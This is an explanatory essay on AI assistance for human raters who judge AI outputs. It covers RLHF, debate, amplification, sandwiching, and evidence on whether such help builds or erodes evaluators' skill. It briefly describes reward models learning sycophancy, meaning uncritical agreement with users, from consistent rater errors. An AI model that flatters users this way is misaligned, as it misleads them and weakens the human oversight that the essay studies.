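# Designing AI assistance that makes human evaluators more capable rather than more dependent

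## How people judge AI outputs and what help they are given

In AI-assisted evaluation, people get help from AI while they judge what AI systems produce. Developers use these judgments to train their models, test them and monitor them in use. The evaluators who make the judgments are usually called raters in writing on data labelling and judges in writing on debate. The help can range from a page of search results to a staged argument between two AI systems, and its designers mostly measure whether evaluators reach the right verdict while they have it. Over months of this work, evaluators may learn to spot weak evidence by themselves, or they may get used to agreeing with a machine and become worse at judging alone. It is largely an open question whether designers can build help that favours the first outcome, and how much time that would take.

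### How a judgment becomes training

*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026), a proposed account of how people learn from checking claims, gives the example of an AI output that says a sports drink improves performance in adults who do not exercise regularly. The only evidence is a randomised trial in which the drink improved the performance of trained athletes. The drink may also work for people who don't exercise regularly, but the trial doesn't show this, so the evaluator should withhold judgment. An evaluator in a hurry will probably accept the claim because the trial is sound and its result is positive.

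Training can pass that mistake on to a model, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater sees a question with two answers and picks the better one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that raters compare answers because people are inconsistent when they assign scores directly. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' picks by giving every answer a score. The developer then trains the AI to produce answers that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting behavior. Human time is expensive, so the reward model does most of the scoring, and a habit shared by a few hundred raters can affect a vast number of answers that no person reads.

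The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired contests, connects picks with scores. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to question x, then

P(raters prefer y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y′) − r(x, y)))

and the gap between the two scores works out as ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of picks that go to y.

An example with invented numbers shows what this does to errors. One answer asserts that the drink works for people who don't exercise, and the other says the evidence doesn't settle it. Careful raters pick the cautious answer 80% of the time, giving it a lead of about 1.4. If raters hit the wrong button at random on one comparison in five, the cautious answer still wins 68% of the time and leads by about 0.75, so training still favors it, but more weakly. But if most raters fail to notice who took part in the trial, and pick the confident answer 60% of the time, that answer leads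 by about 0.4 and the AI learns to make the unsupported claim.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that neural networks tolerate a good deal of random label error, but that a reward model will probably learn an error that is consistent across a whole class of prompts. It may then reward whatever wording the raters wrongly favoured. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes this process for uncritical agreement with the user, from the preference data to a skewed reward to the trained model's behaviour.

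The survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes two newer methods. Direct preference optimisation drops the reward model and trains on the preference pairs themselves, so raters' errors affect the model even more directly. In Constitutional AI, a model critiques and revises its own outputs against written principles. This reduces human labelling, though people still have to judge whether the resulting model behaves well.

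### Why raters need help

Without AI help, human raters are already less accurate than AI at judging some AI outputs. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models and could search the web as they did so. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among several raters was right 80.6% of the time. An AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time.

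On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the human majority vote was right on 71.3%. People caught errors that the AI missed, which is a reason to keep them as raters and help them rather than leave the rating to the AI.

Training a model on raters' verdicts makes its outputs harder for them to judge, because it discourages the mistakes they catch and leaves the ones they overlook. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives this as one reason to expect undetected errors when AI agents carry out safety research. Some outputs are also too difficult for raters to judge from the start. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, mentions code that a human judge cannot assess just by reading it.

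The general problem is called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the ability to supervise models reliably, even once they match or pass human performance. Since the phrase can also mean oversight of a very large number of outputs, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the term "amplified oversight" for the case where AI strengthens the overseer. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target as a verdict as good as the one the overseer would give if she understood all the AI's reasons for an output and could reflect on them without limit.

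### The sports-drink claim with each kind of help

**Retrieved evidence** leaves the most for the evaluator to do. The assistant that Jain and colleagues built splits a sentence into factual claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and proposes a rating. Designers can show all of this or only the search results and quotations. With quotations alone, the evaluator of the drink claim reads a line from the trial report that mentions trained athletes. She has to notice that the phrase matters and compare it with "adults who do not exercise regularly" herself. If the screen also shows the AI's rating, she can finish without reading the quotation, and Jain and colleagues found that raters relied too much on the fuller display.

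**A written critique** points out the flaw. A critic model might write that the trial enrolled only trained athletes and so cannot support a claim about people who don't exercise. The evaluator then has to confirm the problem, which is much easier than finding it. She also has to recognise bad critiques, such as a complaint about the trial's length when the length doesn't affect the verdict. In the methods that Bowman and colleagues group under self-critique, people supervise the critic the same way they supervise the original model, so a rater who is impressed by irrelevant complaints would train the critic to produce more of them.

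**Consultancy** replaces the critic with an advocate. Researchers assign one AI an answer, right or wrong, and it tries to persuade the judge, who questions it for a fixed number of turns and then decides. A consultant defending the drink claim will stress that the trial was randomised and that performance improved. The judge may never hear about the athletes unless she thinks to ask who took part. A consultant defending the other answer will mention the athletes immediately. Researchers use consultancy mainly as a comparison for debate, because it imitates the training signal of ordinary human feedback (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*).

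**Debate** gives the advocate an opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a game with these steps:

1. Two AI agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
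5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each trains to win as often as possible.

One agent, Alice, answers that the evidence supports the drink claim, and the other, Bob, answers that it is insufficient. Alice points out that the trial was randomised and measured performance directly. Bob quotes the sentence saying that the participants were athletes. Alice might reply that the drink should act on everyone's muscles in the same way, and Bob that the trial did not test this. The judge can rely on Bob to raise the point about the athletes, but she still has to recognise that it defeats Alice's argument.

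Debate depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, debates can be short, because good debaters will focus on the one point that decides the matter. In principle, this works even for very large problems. Suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number and gives a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too. Bob picks that half, Alice divides it in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, however long they take. Without debate, such a judge can only check solutions that somebody gives her, which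 limits her to NP, a class that most computer scientists believe is much smaller. They offer the result as an analogy, and experiments are needed to find out whether it holds for human judges and informal arguments.

Debate also requires less human judging than the description suggests, because a reward model can imitate the judge and decide most of the debates during training. After training, the system can answer the question without a debate.

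**Amplification** has the person ask the questions. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start from the idea that someone who can't answer a hard question can often split it into easier ones. They write H for the human and X for the AI in training:

1. H receives a question and poses a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. After several rounds of this, H combines the subanswers into a full answer.
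3. Another model, H′, learns to imitate H's choices, and produces most of the training examples from then on.
4. X learns to give, in one go, the answer that the whole team produced.

The cycle then repeats with a better X. For the drink claim, H might ask whom the claim is about, whom the trial studied, and whether any other trial studied people who don't exercise. X answers "adults who do not exercise regularly", "trained athletes" and "no", and H concludes that the evidence is insufficient. Once X has learned to assess such claims without breaking them down, H can ask whether an entire advertisement for the drink is accurate, with the original question as one of the parts. Christiano and colleagues use the larger example of comparing two designs for a public transit system, which breaks down into costs, usefulness and risks, and then into further questions about each.

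Christiano and colleagues tested their method on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, using a hand-written program in place of a human. The system needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a problem, while a model that learned the puzzles directly needed tens of millions of correct answers. This result is encouraging about the training method, but as Christiano and colleagues point out, it doesn't show whether people can split up real questions well.

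### Sandwiching

These forms of help are hard to compare because nobody can mark the answers to the questions that matter most. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) suggests a way around this called sandwiching. Experimenters choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The weaker group supervises the model using the help being tested, and tries to match the stronger group's judgments without talking to them. Cotra's examples include people who can't program supervising a model that writes short functions. For the drink claim, lay evaluators would work with the AI, and specialists in exercise trials would mark their verdicts afterwards.

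Bowman and colleagues describe this as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work with the model until they are convinced it does the task well. The experts check the model's performance only after that. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the form of help and try again. The aim is a technique that works on the first attempt, because no experts will be able to check a model that outperforms everyone.

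Their first experiment was simpler, using multiple-choice questions with known answers in place of experts. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. Some answered specialised exam questions. Others had five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story, which was too little time to read it. When they could consult an unreliable chatbot, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot did alone and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided.

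The study was small, with five people on each task and 100 questions. The researchers also excluded one participant per task who did too well alone to count as a non-expert. On the exam questions, that person scored 84% unaided, against 57% for the others. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues later reanalysed earlier work and attributed part of the success of simple protocols like this one to knowledge the humans had and the models lacked. That advantage presumably shrinks as models improve.

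Sandwiching measures assisted accuracy, the share of judgments that evaluators get right with help. Their unaided scores serve as a baseline to show that the task is hard enough for help to matter. The design does not have the same people judge new items alone afterward.

### The evaluator as a fixed component

The protocols have the same omission. In amplification, the model X improves from cycle to cycle, but the human H does not. Christiano and colleagues keep retraining H′, the imitation of the human, but they say this is because X's answers change and H must respond to new material. They also expect H's job to shift from answering questions to coordinating copies of X, but they don't consider whether the person gets better or worse at either task.

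Irving and colleagues deliberately kept the judge from learning during their one experiment on debate. The judge was a small neural network that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them. Continuing to train it during the debates would have required the correct answers, which debate is meant to do without. The same difficulty applies to human judges, because someone or something must supply the feedback that teaches them.

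Later theory still treats the human judge as fixed. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) models the human as a function that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers. The function can be wrong on a small fraction of questions, and Irving counts the training of judges among the design choices around it, but it has no input for what the person has judged before. Jain and colleagues note that standard methods for dividing work between people and AI also treat the human as a static oracle, although the raters in their own study improved with practice.

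The people who proposed these protocols recognized that judges can learn. The 2018 debate paper lists five possible remedies for biased judges, the last of which is that people might be taught to judge better or might improve with practice. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, ask which kinds of training would work best, and cite research in which a brief course in probability still improved people's forecasts one to two years later. They also suspect that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability, which would make any change in that ability important. Cotra lists training the human workers among the likely ingredients of a successful sandwiching project. These proposals all concern preparing the judge, and none addresses how the protocol affects her while she uses it.

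An evaluator who has judged two hundred debates will read the drink claim differently than she would have on her first day. She may immediately ask who took part in the trial, or she may wait for Bob to bring it up. The models of debate and amplification represent both evaluators with the same H.

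## What it means for an evaluator to be capable or dependent, and why it matters

An evaluator's AI-assisted scores don't show whether two hundred debates have improved or weakened her judgment, so finding out requires other measurements.

Sandwiching experiments report *assisted accuracy*, the share of judgments an evaluator gets right with AI help. *Unaided accuracy* is the share she gets right on new items without that help. The items have to be new because she could repeat a verdict she remembers. *Delayed unaided accuracy* is unaided accuracy measured days or months after practice. It tests lasting skill, because what people can do at the end of a practice session is a poor guide to what they keep.

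In an "unaided" test, the evaluator works without the AI but may still have a search engine or the text of the trial. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) asks researchers to state which resources people had, because judging a claim from supplied evidence is a different ability from judging it from memory.

*Over-reliance* means accepting the AI's verdict when it is wrong and the evaluator would have done better alone. Even a skilled evaluator in a hurry can approve the drink claim because the assistant did, although she would have noticed the athletes within a minute on her own. *Dependence* means that an evaluator judges well only with the AI's help, because using it has weakened her skill or kept it from forming.

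Over-reliance can fall while an evaluator grows more dependent, because over-reliance means accepting an assistant's mistake that she would have avoided on her own. If she no longer thinks to ask who took part in a trial, she would get the drink claim wrong with or without the assistant, so accepting its mistake doesn't count as over-reliance. Researchers who tracked only over-reliance could therefore record an improvement as she lost her skill.

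### Three raters

The following hypothetical example distinguishes dependence from conditions that resemble it. Without AI help, Maya, Tom and Ines each judge 70 of 100 claims correctly (35 of the 50 that the evidence supports and 35 of the 50 that it doesn't). They then work for six months with an assistant that is right 90% of the time, and afterwards judge 100 new claims alone.

| | Correct with the assistant | Correct alone, six months on | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
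|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 92% | 72% | 36 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Tom | 90% | 58% | 40 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Ines | 80% | 70% | 25 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

Maya trusts a good assistant sensibly. She accepts most of its verdicts and looks harder at the odd ones. Her accuracy drops by 20 points when she loses the assistant, but she judges alone as well as she ever did, so the drop reflects how much the assistant was helping her.

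Tom's drop is 32 points, and this time part of it reflects lost skill. Working alone, he scores 12 points lower than he did six months earlier, mostly because he now lets unsupported claims through. Without the earlier score, nobody could tell how much of the drop came from the quality of the tool and how much from Tom getting worse.

Ines has become more suspicious of all claims. She catches ten more unsupported claims than before but also rejects ten more sound ones, so her overall accuracy hasn't changed. If the test had contained only unsupported claims, her score would have risen from 70% to 90%, and she would have looked like the top student. A test of evaluators therefore needs both sound and flawed claims, scored separately.

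### How to tell them apart

Even the case against Tom's assistant is unproven. He might have got worse in six months without it, because he was bored or because the new claims were harder. To blame the assistant, researchers need people like Tom who spent the six months some other way. The design that Trattner proposes for checking claims has four stages:

1. In a pretest, everyone judges claims without AI.
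2. Researchers assign people at random to a form of practice. Some practise with the AI, some practise on similar claims without it, and some do an unrelated activity for the same length of time.
3. In a withdrawal test straight after practice, people in the AI groups judge new claims, and chance decides whether they have the assistant for each one.
4. In a delayed test, perhaps one or two weeks later, everyone judges new claims without AI.

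Two quantities come out of this. Let Y be 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for a wrong one, and let E stand for the average over people and claims. For practice condition c and comparison condition k,

Tool-Removal Cost(c) = E[Y now, with the tool, after c] − E[Y now, without the tool, after c]

Epistemic Transfer Effect(c, k) = E[Y later, without the tool, after c] − E[Y later, without the tool, after k]

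The Tool-Removal Cost, which is 20 points for Maya and 32 for Tom, can grow because the tool gets better or because the person gets worse, so Trattner warns against treating it as a measure of dependence. Evidence on skill has to come from the transfer effect, whose sign depends on the comparison. In his made-up example, people score 70% on the delayed test after practice with AI, 70% after practice without it and 60% after no practice. The AI users learned something, but no more than they would have by working alone. If they also did 20 points better whenever they had the tool, Trattner would call the extra performance "on loan".

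When a developer decides whether to give raters an assistant, the most important comparison is with practice without AI, because that is what the raters would otherwise do.

Trattner describes a study in which 552 American adults practised on ten health claims. One group saw the AI's answer first, another saw the evidence and had to commit to a judgment before the answer appeared, and a third practised from sources alone. The two AI groups then judged eight new claims, the first four with the assistant and the last four without. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in the answer-first group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in the evidence-first group. Because the assisted claims always came first, these drops combine the effect of losing the assistant with any effect of tiredness or other changes during the test.

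A median of eight days later, 474 of them returned and judged sixteen new claims without AI. The result for the two AI groups was inconclusive. A test for a difference between them just missed significance (p = .052), and an equivalence test could not show that they were within five percentage points of each other. This matters for reading the whole literature, because papers often report "no significant difference" as "no effect", and a small study can easily miss a real effect.

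A week is also a short follow-up. Trattner recommends longer ones for people who will use a tool throughout their working lives, as most professional evaluators will.

### Four weeks with a persuasive chatbot

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, ran repeated withdrawals over a month. They asked 67 people, recruited online, whether news items were real or fake. Each item was a headline with a picture, and an AI had generated the fakes. There were sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4, each in three parts:

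- People judged four items alone, two of them real and two fake.
- They discussed the same four items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, then judged them again. The chatbot searched the web and argued for the correct answer, for up to nine exchanges per item.
- They judged four new items alone.

Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by 21.3 percentage points on average. On the new items that followed, accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower at week 4 than at week 0. Both figures appear with a percent sign in the paper's abstract, but they are differences in percentage points.

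The 15.3-point fall doesn't measure lasting skill, because people judged those items minutes after using the chatbot. The items at the start of each session are a closer measure, since by then people had gone two weeks without it. Accuracy on those items was 6.8 points lower at week 4 than at week 0, but the 95% confidence interval, from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, is compatible with no change. Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger fall came partly from fatigue or from a short-lived habit of leaning on the chatbot, and that people recovered between sessions.

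Accuracy on fake items, measured right after people talked with the chatbot, fell by about 13 points per fortnight, while accuracy on real items barely changed. If people had only become more trusting, the reverse of Ines's case, they should also have become better at accepting real items. They didn't, so their ability to tell real from fake seems to have declined, at least in the minutes after a conversation.

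The biggest problem is that no control group did the same three sessions without a chatbot. People who judge news pictures for 40 minutes at a time may well be less careful by the third session even without a chatbot, and that alone could produce a decline. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that a group without AI would help to identify the cause.

Each person judged at most four items in each part of a session, so the data can't identify which individuals became dependent. With four items, a person can score only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The group result is more reliable because the 67 people made up to 268 judgments in each part. The published test statistic implies a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 24 points for the fall, so chance variation between people is an unlikely explanation. Variation between items is harder to rule out, because the whole pool contained 49 items and the analysis adjusts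 for differences between people but not for some fakes being harder than others.

Rani and colleagues started with 55 items, ran them all through the chatbot's system, and removed the six it misjudged. This inflates the gain, since a chatbot that argued just as persuasively for the wrong answer on one item in nine would have helped less. It also means the study couldn't measure over-reliance, because the chatbot never gave a wrong verdict for people to accept. People changed their minds in 81% of the conversations they entered with a wrong answer and kept their answer in 99% of those they entered with a right one, which was sensible given that the chatbot was always right.

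In an exploratory analysis, Rani and colleagues had a language model label what the chatbot did in the conversations. When the chatbot asked guided questions, people did slightly worse on fakes during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18) and better on new fakes afterwards (0.29). We would expect this pattern if the questions made the task harder at first but helped people learn. However, the second correlation was barely significant in an analysis of 21 kinds of conversational move, and guided questions correlated even more strongly with how well people judged *before* the chatbot spoke (0.46). The chatbot knew whether each person's first answer was right and adjusted its approach, so it may have asked more guided questions of people who were already good at the task.

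The participants' impressions were unreliable. Eighteen of the 67 began as sceptics and came to believe that the chatbot had taught them something, but the group's unaided scores showed no improvement. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) reports the same mismatch among 85 participants, where an ordinary chatbot left people feeling that they understood a lot but produced the least learning. Asking evaluators whether they have improved therefore cannot replace testing them.

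Rani and colleagues showed fairly well that a month of good, persuasive explanations did not detectably improve participants' judgment of new items. It is still unclear whether the explanations did lasting damage.

### Why unaided skill might matter

A developer could reasonably reply that none of this matters as long as the assisted judgments are good. The argument for caring goes like this:

1. A human judgment is worth having for the information it adds to what the AI already supplies.
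2. A copied verdict adds none.
3. Spotting a wrong verdict takes skill of one's own.
4. Help that gives answers weakens this skill or keeps it from forming.

If all four premises are true, a developer who gives raters this kind of help will gradually lose what the raters are there to provide.

The obvious objection is that AI raters are already better, as the AI was overall in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. But a rater can be less accurate than the AI and still add information, provided that she makes different mistakes. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, a person on 75%, and their errors are independent. When they agree, the answer is right 92% of the time:

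(0.8 × 0.75) / (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25) ≈ 0.92

When they disagree, the AI is right only 57% of the time, so the developer learns which answers need another look.

A rater who copies every verdict from the AI agrees with it every time, but the answers she approves are still right only 80% of the time. The developer believes it has two opinions when it has only one. If she copies half the verdicts and judges the rest herself, she and the AI are right 85% of the time when they agree. If she judges everything herself but her own accuracy has fallen to 55%, that figure is 83%. Copying and loss of skill do similar damage, and the developer can't detect either from her rate of agreement, which is highest when she copies everything.

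Real errors aren't fully independent, so these figures overstate how much the human adds. Jain and colleagues' data give a more cautious estimate. When they replaced the AI's least confident verdicts, on about 15% of the sentences, with the human majority vote, overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain is statistically solid but not very large. As AI raters improve, the set of questions on which people beat them will presumably shrink. If no such questions remain for some kind of fact-checking, the first premise gives no reason to employ people there or to preserve their skill.

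This objection has limits, though. Jain and colleagues could measure the AI's accuracy only because they could compare its verdicts with correct labels from high-quality human raters. Any claim that an AI rater is accurate depends on somebody's judgment. If those human raters had copied their labels from the AI, it would have scored 100%. Also, some ratings concern what people want, and for these the rater's own reaction is the information needed, so there is no better-informed AI to defer to.

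Evaluators need skill to catch errors, but skill is not enough. Trattner's *Verification Learning Theory* cites an experiment by Shaw and Nave in which correct AI advice made people about 25 percentage points more accurate and wrong advice made them about 15 points less accurate. The people who lost those 15 points would have been right on their own, so they had the skill and didn't use it. The same numbers also show why raters accept advice so readily. If the two effects stay constant, people's usual response to AI advice raises their average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than 37.5% of the time.

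The risk of an outage is a weak reason for raters to be able to work without an AI assistant, because the developer can usually wait until it is running again. In hospitals, though, computer failure is the standard answer to people who say that nobody needs to manage without the help because it will always be there. Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), mentions cyberattacks and compromised IT systems.

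A stronger reason dependence matters is that the available help can be wrong, as it was in every trial where Shaw and Nave's participants lost accuracy. Adding more AI only partly solves this. In a debate, Bob can point out the error, but a judge without some skill of her own will side with whichever debater sounds more convincing, and a second AI with the same blind spot as the first won't raise the point at all. So the skill worth protecting may be narrower than "judging without help". An evaluator probably doesn't need to remember how to search for trial reports, but she does need to remember that a result in athletes may not apply to everyone else, or she can't tell whether Bob's objection is good.

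### Whether professionals lose skills they already have

The premise that help erodes skill can mean that help keeps a skill from forming or that it makes an established skill decay. Experiments with students mostly concern the first. The second is more relevant to evaluators who can already judge well, and the best-known evidence on it comes from doctors.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three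 months after the centres introduced such a system. The later period included examinations without AI because the system was on some days and off on others, as part of a trial.

The detection rate in those examinations fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

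The drop has several other possible explanations. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience can lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise in colonoscopies to Poland's suspension of its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The patients may therefore also have differed between the two periods in ways that age and sex don't capture. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that some of this could be regression to the mean,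 the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

In the study's examinations *with* AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved without AI a few months before. The difference could be chance. But if the AI helps at all, and the only change was that the doctors had become less skilled at working without it, the rate with AI should have been at least as high as the earlier one. The lower rate suggests either that the doctors had also become less careful when using the AI, or that something about the patients or the workload made adenomas harder to find. The second possibility would account for part of the headline result.

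Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
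| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. This is reassuring but isn't conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The phases always came in the same order, and no group went without AI throughout. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14.

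*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports a larger study that supports the same conclusion. Okumura and colleagues tracked 53 doctors through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. In examinations without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who started with low rates stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), welcomes this as evidence that AI can teach doctors who are already proficient, but notes that the data came from one centre and that the research team included developers of the AI system. The doctors may also have improved over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), a retrospective study of six beginners, those who trained with AI later did better on the usual quality measures.

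*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill through AI and found only the Polish study. That study's result is confounded and two other studies failed to repeat it, so it is weak evidence that AI help destroys expertise.

The studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. The news study found a similar pattern, with a marked fall minutes after people used the chatbot and little or none two weeks later. Both results would make sense if using AI weakens vigilance, the habit of looking hard, and people recover it once they know they can't rely on the AI. This is a guess from two uncontrolled studies. If it is right, evaluators are better off than if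 they had lost skill, but those who use an assistant every day would rarely get the break they need to recover.

A polyp detector is also an imperfect model for rating assistance. It points to a spot and leaves the doctor to decide what it is, so it resembles a written critique more than a finished verdict. Evidence on finished answers comes from other work. Trattner cites an experiment in which management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4, but afterwards knew neither more nor less than colleagues who had used ordinary online resources. In his paper on measurement, he also cites a study by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people with a series of decisions but left their later performance no better or worse. Raters can improve with practice, as Jain and colleagues' did. On present evidence, it is safer to limit the fourth premise to the claim that help which supplies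 the answer often fails to build skill. Such help may also strip skill from people who already have it, but that claim is much less well supported.

Even if the Polish result is real, it may not be a bad thing. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), describes it as "skill reallocation". Doctors who can count on the AI to notice polyps may stop scanning every frame and concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues compare this to what happened with calculators and autopilot. On this view, what matters is how well doctors work with the tool, so testing them without it measures the wrong skill.

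The best objection to this argument is that a tool can be useful without making its user more capable. For some tasks that is correct, and Trattner agrees that a calculator can be valuable without teaching anyone arithmetic. But an evaluator's job is to check AI, whereas accountants don't spend their days checking whether calculators are right. The comparison with autopilot also weakens the objection. Trattner cites research by Casner and colleagues, who found that airline pilots' rarely practised skills, especially mental ones such as navigating and recalling procedures, deteriorate in automated cockpits.

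Van de Sande and colleagues still want doctors to keep their unaided skills. They recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately, and schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. A developer could do much the same with raters by hiding the assistant on a small random share of items whose answers the developer already knows. After a few months, it would have a record of each rater's unaided accuracy and would at least know whether more of its raters were like Maya or like Tom.

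## Desirable difficulty and how it differs from mere difficulty

A developer that found most of its raters were like Tom could make them work alone more often. It could also try to change the assistant so that people get better at judging while they use it. The second idea draws on research on human learning. Some conditions slow people down and lower their scores during practice but raise their scores later. Psychologists call these *desirable difficulties*. Most ways of making a job harder don't improve later performance.

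### Practice scores and lasting skill

*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) distinguishes performance from learning, which are easy to confuse. Performance is what people can do during practice or immediately afterwards, and it goes up and down. Learning is a fairly permanent change in what they know or can do, which shows up after a delay and in new settings.

It is possible to learn without performing any better. In a classic experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. Some rats always found food at the end and some never did. A third group got no food until day 11, and until then made as many errors as the rats that never got any. Once the food appeared, their errors dropped almost immediately to about the level of the rats that had always had it. They had been learning the maze all along but had no reason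 to show it.

People can also perform better without learning much. *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) describes an experiment by Shea and Morgan in which people practised knocking down small barriers in three different orders, 18 times each. One group practised one order at a time, and the other practised all three in a random mixture. The first group improved faster, so if the experimenters had stopped at the end of practice, they would have recommended the wrong method. Ten days later, on a test that mixed the three orders, the first group seemed to have learned almost nothing, while the second did far better. On a test that took one order at a time, the groups scored about the same.

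A rater's assisted accuracy is performance in this sense. It can rise for months while she learns nothing, or dip while she is learning a lot from the help she gets.

### Storage strength and retrieval strength

Elizabeth and Robert Bjork, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, explain these results by proposing that every memory has two strengths. *Storage strength* is how firmly a fact or skill is entrenched and how well it connects with other things a person knows. *Retrieval strength* is how easily it currently comes to mind, which depends on how recently the person used it and on the cues around them. During a hotel stay, your room number has high retrieval strength and low storage strength. Your childhood phone number may have high storage strength but low retrieval strength.

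The theory makes three assumptions:

1. Current performance depends only on retrieval strength.
2. Storage strength slows the loss of retrieval strength and makes it easier to regain.
3. Practice adds little storage strength when retrieval strength is already at its highest. Some forgetting makes the next round of practice worth more.

Together, these assumptions explain why easy practice is deceptive. Reviewing something that is fresh in your mind feels productive because you recall it correctly, but it adds little lasting learning. People can observe only their retrieval strength, so they tend to mistake it for storage strength.

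Suppose an evaluator has just read Bob's objection that the sports-drink trial enrolled only athletes. The question "who took part?" is fresh in her mind, so using it to reach the right verdict should teach her little. She should learn more if she has to come up with the same question herself a week later, for a claim about a reading app. This extrapolates from the Bjorks' theory, which they developed to explain memory and motor skills, not the evaluation of evidence. The theory also doesn't specify how much forgetting is best, and if she has forgotten the question entirely, she may just get the claim wrong.

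### Generating an answer

People remember an answer better if they work it out than if they read it. In the standard experiment, some people read the word pair "winter – snow" while others see "winter – s _ _ _" and fill in the rest. The second group later remembers more of the words. The Bjorks think that working out an answer from cues and prior knowledge exercises the retrieval that people will need later. Psychologists have proposed many other explanations, and McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues tested seven theories against 310 experiments in *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*.

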